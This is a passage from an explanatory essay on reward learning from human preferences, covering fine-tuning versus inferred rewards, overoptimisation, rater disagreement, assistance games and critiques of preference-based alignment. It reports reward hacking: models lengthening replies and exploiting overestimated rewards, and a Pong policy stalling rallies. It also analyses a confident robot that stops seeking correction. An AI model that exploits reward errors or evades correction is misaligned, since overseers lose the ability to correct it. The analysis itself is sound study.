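|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the demonstrations | 79.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 82.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then maximising helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 73.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then the inferred reward | 85.8% |
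| The inferred reward without fine-tuning | 72.1% |

The inferred reward therefore improved on ordinary fine-tuning. It also did better than maximising the two scores, presumably because good replies balance them against other features. But its lead over DPO was small, and with a different language model, maximising the scores won 75.9% of comparisons and the inferred reward only 61.8%.

### Predicting with a reward and optimising it

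To get the 85.8% win rate, the researchers kept refitting the reward as the model changed. When they fitted it once and then froze it, the win rate fell to 58.1%, far below that of fine-tuning alone. The frozen reward gave higher scores to longer replies, so the model learned to write them. Its average reply grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged only 532. By the end, the discriminator scored a demonstration higher than one of the model's own replies only about 8% of the time.

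The frozen reward had been reasonably good at distinguishing demonstrations from the replies it was fitted to. It failed because optimisation produced replies unlike any of those. A predictor's accuracy depends on its average error over the cases that occur, but an optimiser selects the cases with the highest predicted reward, including those where the reward is most overestimated.

The formula for the penalised optimum shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the correct reward for every reply is zero, but the learned reward mistakenly gives 20 to one bizarre reply that the reference model produces once in a million replies. The average error is 0.00002, so almost any test of prediction would miss it. The table shows how often the optimised policy gives that reply.

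| Strength of penalty, β | Probability of the bizarre reply |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.005% |
| 2 | 2.2% |
| 1 | 99.8% |

A strong penalty protects against such errors, but it also keeps the model close to the reference model's own faults.

Christiano and colleagues had seen the same problem in 2017. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, some policies behaved strangely. In Pong, one learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to long rallies that repeated the same pattern. The researchers concluded that people generally need to keep giving feedback while the policy is learning. This is practical for Pong, where a bad policy does no harm while people correct it. It is much less practical for rare or dangerous situations, where people have also left the least evidence of what they want.

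Refitting the reward also assumes that somebody can recognise the new failures. Wiliński and colleagues used a fixed set of demonstrations as their reference point, and excessive length was easy to detect. Removing length from the features worked almost as well as refitting and achieved a win rate of 83.7%, but an analyst has to know which feature to remove.

### Whose choices and which choices

A reward learned from comparisons depends on who made the comparisons and what they were asked. Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors one or two sentences describing each task. For a four-legged robot, they asked the contractors to prefer clips in which it was standing upright. The resulting reward therefore reflects the researchers' goals at least as much as the contractors'.

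People may also disagree. Suppose six raters out of ten always prefer reply A and four always prefer reply B. The Bradley–Terry model gives A a reward ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, higher than B's, as if everyone slightly preferred A. If the reference model gives each reply half the time and β is 0.1, optimising for this reward makes the trained model give A 98% of the time, so the four raters who prefer B almost never get it.

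A person's choices can also differ from their considered judgement. The viewer who stays up for another episode may think the next morning that they should have gone to bed. Even a choice that people would defend can mislead, as when drivers' use of a gated road in Google Maps revealed an error in the map rather than a preference for gated roads. Asking people to compare outcomes can help, since the viewer can judge the two evenings without being tempted by either, but comparisons made in three to five seconds hardly reflect considered judgement.

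*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests treating many mistakes as the result of using limited time and attention sensibly. Under such a model, the longer someone has thought about a decision, the stronger the evidence it gives of what they want. This might supply the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann showed behaviour alone can't provide. But the model would have to be right about why people make mistakes, and it does little to correct for the mistakes of someone who has thought for a long time from false information.

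### Keeping the reward uncertain

Given these sources of error, Stuart Russell has argued that a machine should never treat its estimate of human preferences as final. In 2016, Russell, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned this idea into a formal model that researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a robot both try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot learns about the reward by watching the person, who therefore has a reason to teach it. Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a special case in which the person can only state preferences.

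Uncertainty about what the person values gives the robot a reason to accept correction. Suppose the robot's plan is equally likely to be worth +4 or −2 to the person, and doing nothing is worth zero. Going ahead is worth 1 on average. If the robot asks first, and the person allows the plan only when it is good, the average rises to 2. A robot that was certain the plan was worth 1 would expect no benefit from asking.

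This argument depends on how well the person chooses. If the person follows the exponential formula with β = 1, asking is worth 1.84, which is still better than going ahead. With β = 0.1, the person chooses almost at random, so asking is worth only 0.75 and the robot does better by going ahead.

The robot also loses its reason to ask as it becomes confident. If it is 99% sure that the plan is worth +4, going ahead is worth 3.94 and asking someone with β = 1 is worth 3.89. This is fine if the robot is right, but a robot that misunderstands how people choose can become just as confident in the wrong reward, and it will then stop asking when it most needs correction. Uncertainty protects people only if the robot still treats the true reward as a serious possibility and has a reasonable model of people's mistakes.

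Full Bayesian inference over rewards is also hard for large models. Christiano and colleagues used a less computationally demanding substitute, training several reward networks on different samples of the comparisons and asking people about the clips on which the networks disagreed most. They call this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing clips at random. Networks trained on similar data can also make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't guarantee that they are right.

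### Whether preferences are the right target

Tan and colleagues argue that even a perfect record of someone's preferences would not adequately describe their values, and that AI systems should not simply try to satisfy preferences.

Part of their case concerns whether a single number can represent a person's preferences. They give the example of someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may be unable to say that either option is better or that the two are equally good. If people in this position choose each option half the time, the exponential model assigns the options equal value. We could test this by adding to one option a benefit that the same people value at 2 in other choices. If the options were equal before, 88% should now choose the improved one. If many more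 than 12% still choose the other, the original options were hard to compare rather than equal.

Commitments are also hard to represent with rewards that add up over steps. A promise has to be included in the state, like the tolls already paid under a daily cap, so the analyst has to know in advance which parts of the past matter.

Tan and colleagues' deeper objection is that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. Preferences change as people learn and reflect, and people adapt to what is available, so someone with few opportunities may stop wanting more. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that interaction with an AI system can itself change what people want. Suppose an app gradually gets someone to want more outrage in their news and then supplies it. Judged by a reward fitted to the person's latest choices, the app would appear to serve them well, because those choices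 alone don't show whether the app shaped what they want.

Instead, Tan and colleagues propose that an AI system should meet standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should agree on these standards. An assistant could then refuse a harmful request even if the user strongly preferred that it comply.

Defenders of reward learning can reply that the exponential model can also be applied to questions that aren't about personal preference. A developer can ask which of two replies a good assistant would give and fit a reward to the answers. Tan and colleagues recognise that developers often already ask for such judgements, for example about how well a reply follows instructions. They respond that a reward learned for one purpose is unlikely to work for others. Learning such a reward also still assumes that every consideration can be traded off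 against every other.

One difficulty with the proposal is that people disagree about standards as well as preferences, and someone has to decide whose agreement counts. Tan and colleagues also acknowledge that any representation of preferences has to balance richness against ease of use. A complete list of someone's comparisons between possible futures would leave out very little, but it would be enormous and give little guidance in a new situation.

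The two sides are closer on practical matters. Tan and colleagues accept reward learning for limited tasks such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving homework problems, where people are usually willing to weigh one consideration against another. The taxi studies involve this kind of task. They also accept using different rewards in different contexts, much as Wiliński and colleagues did for adults and children. They object mainly to using one reward for a general assistant that deals with someone's whole life over many years.

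### Values in writing

Developers also state values in words. Anthropic, for example, has written a document it calls a constitution, which describes how its Claude models should act and why. A written explanation can give reasons that a model would otherwise have to infer from examples.

Jeon and colleagues' framework suggests how to interpret stated goals. It treats a written reward as a choice the designer made because of the behaviour they expected it to produce. For example, someone who tells a car to minimise travel time was probably thinking of ordinary roads. The instruction is good evidence of what they want on those roads, but very weak evidence that they would want the car to take a short cut across a park.
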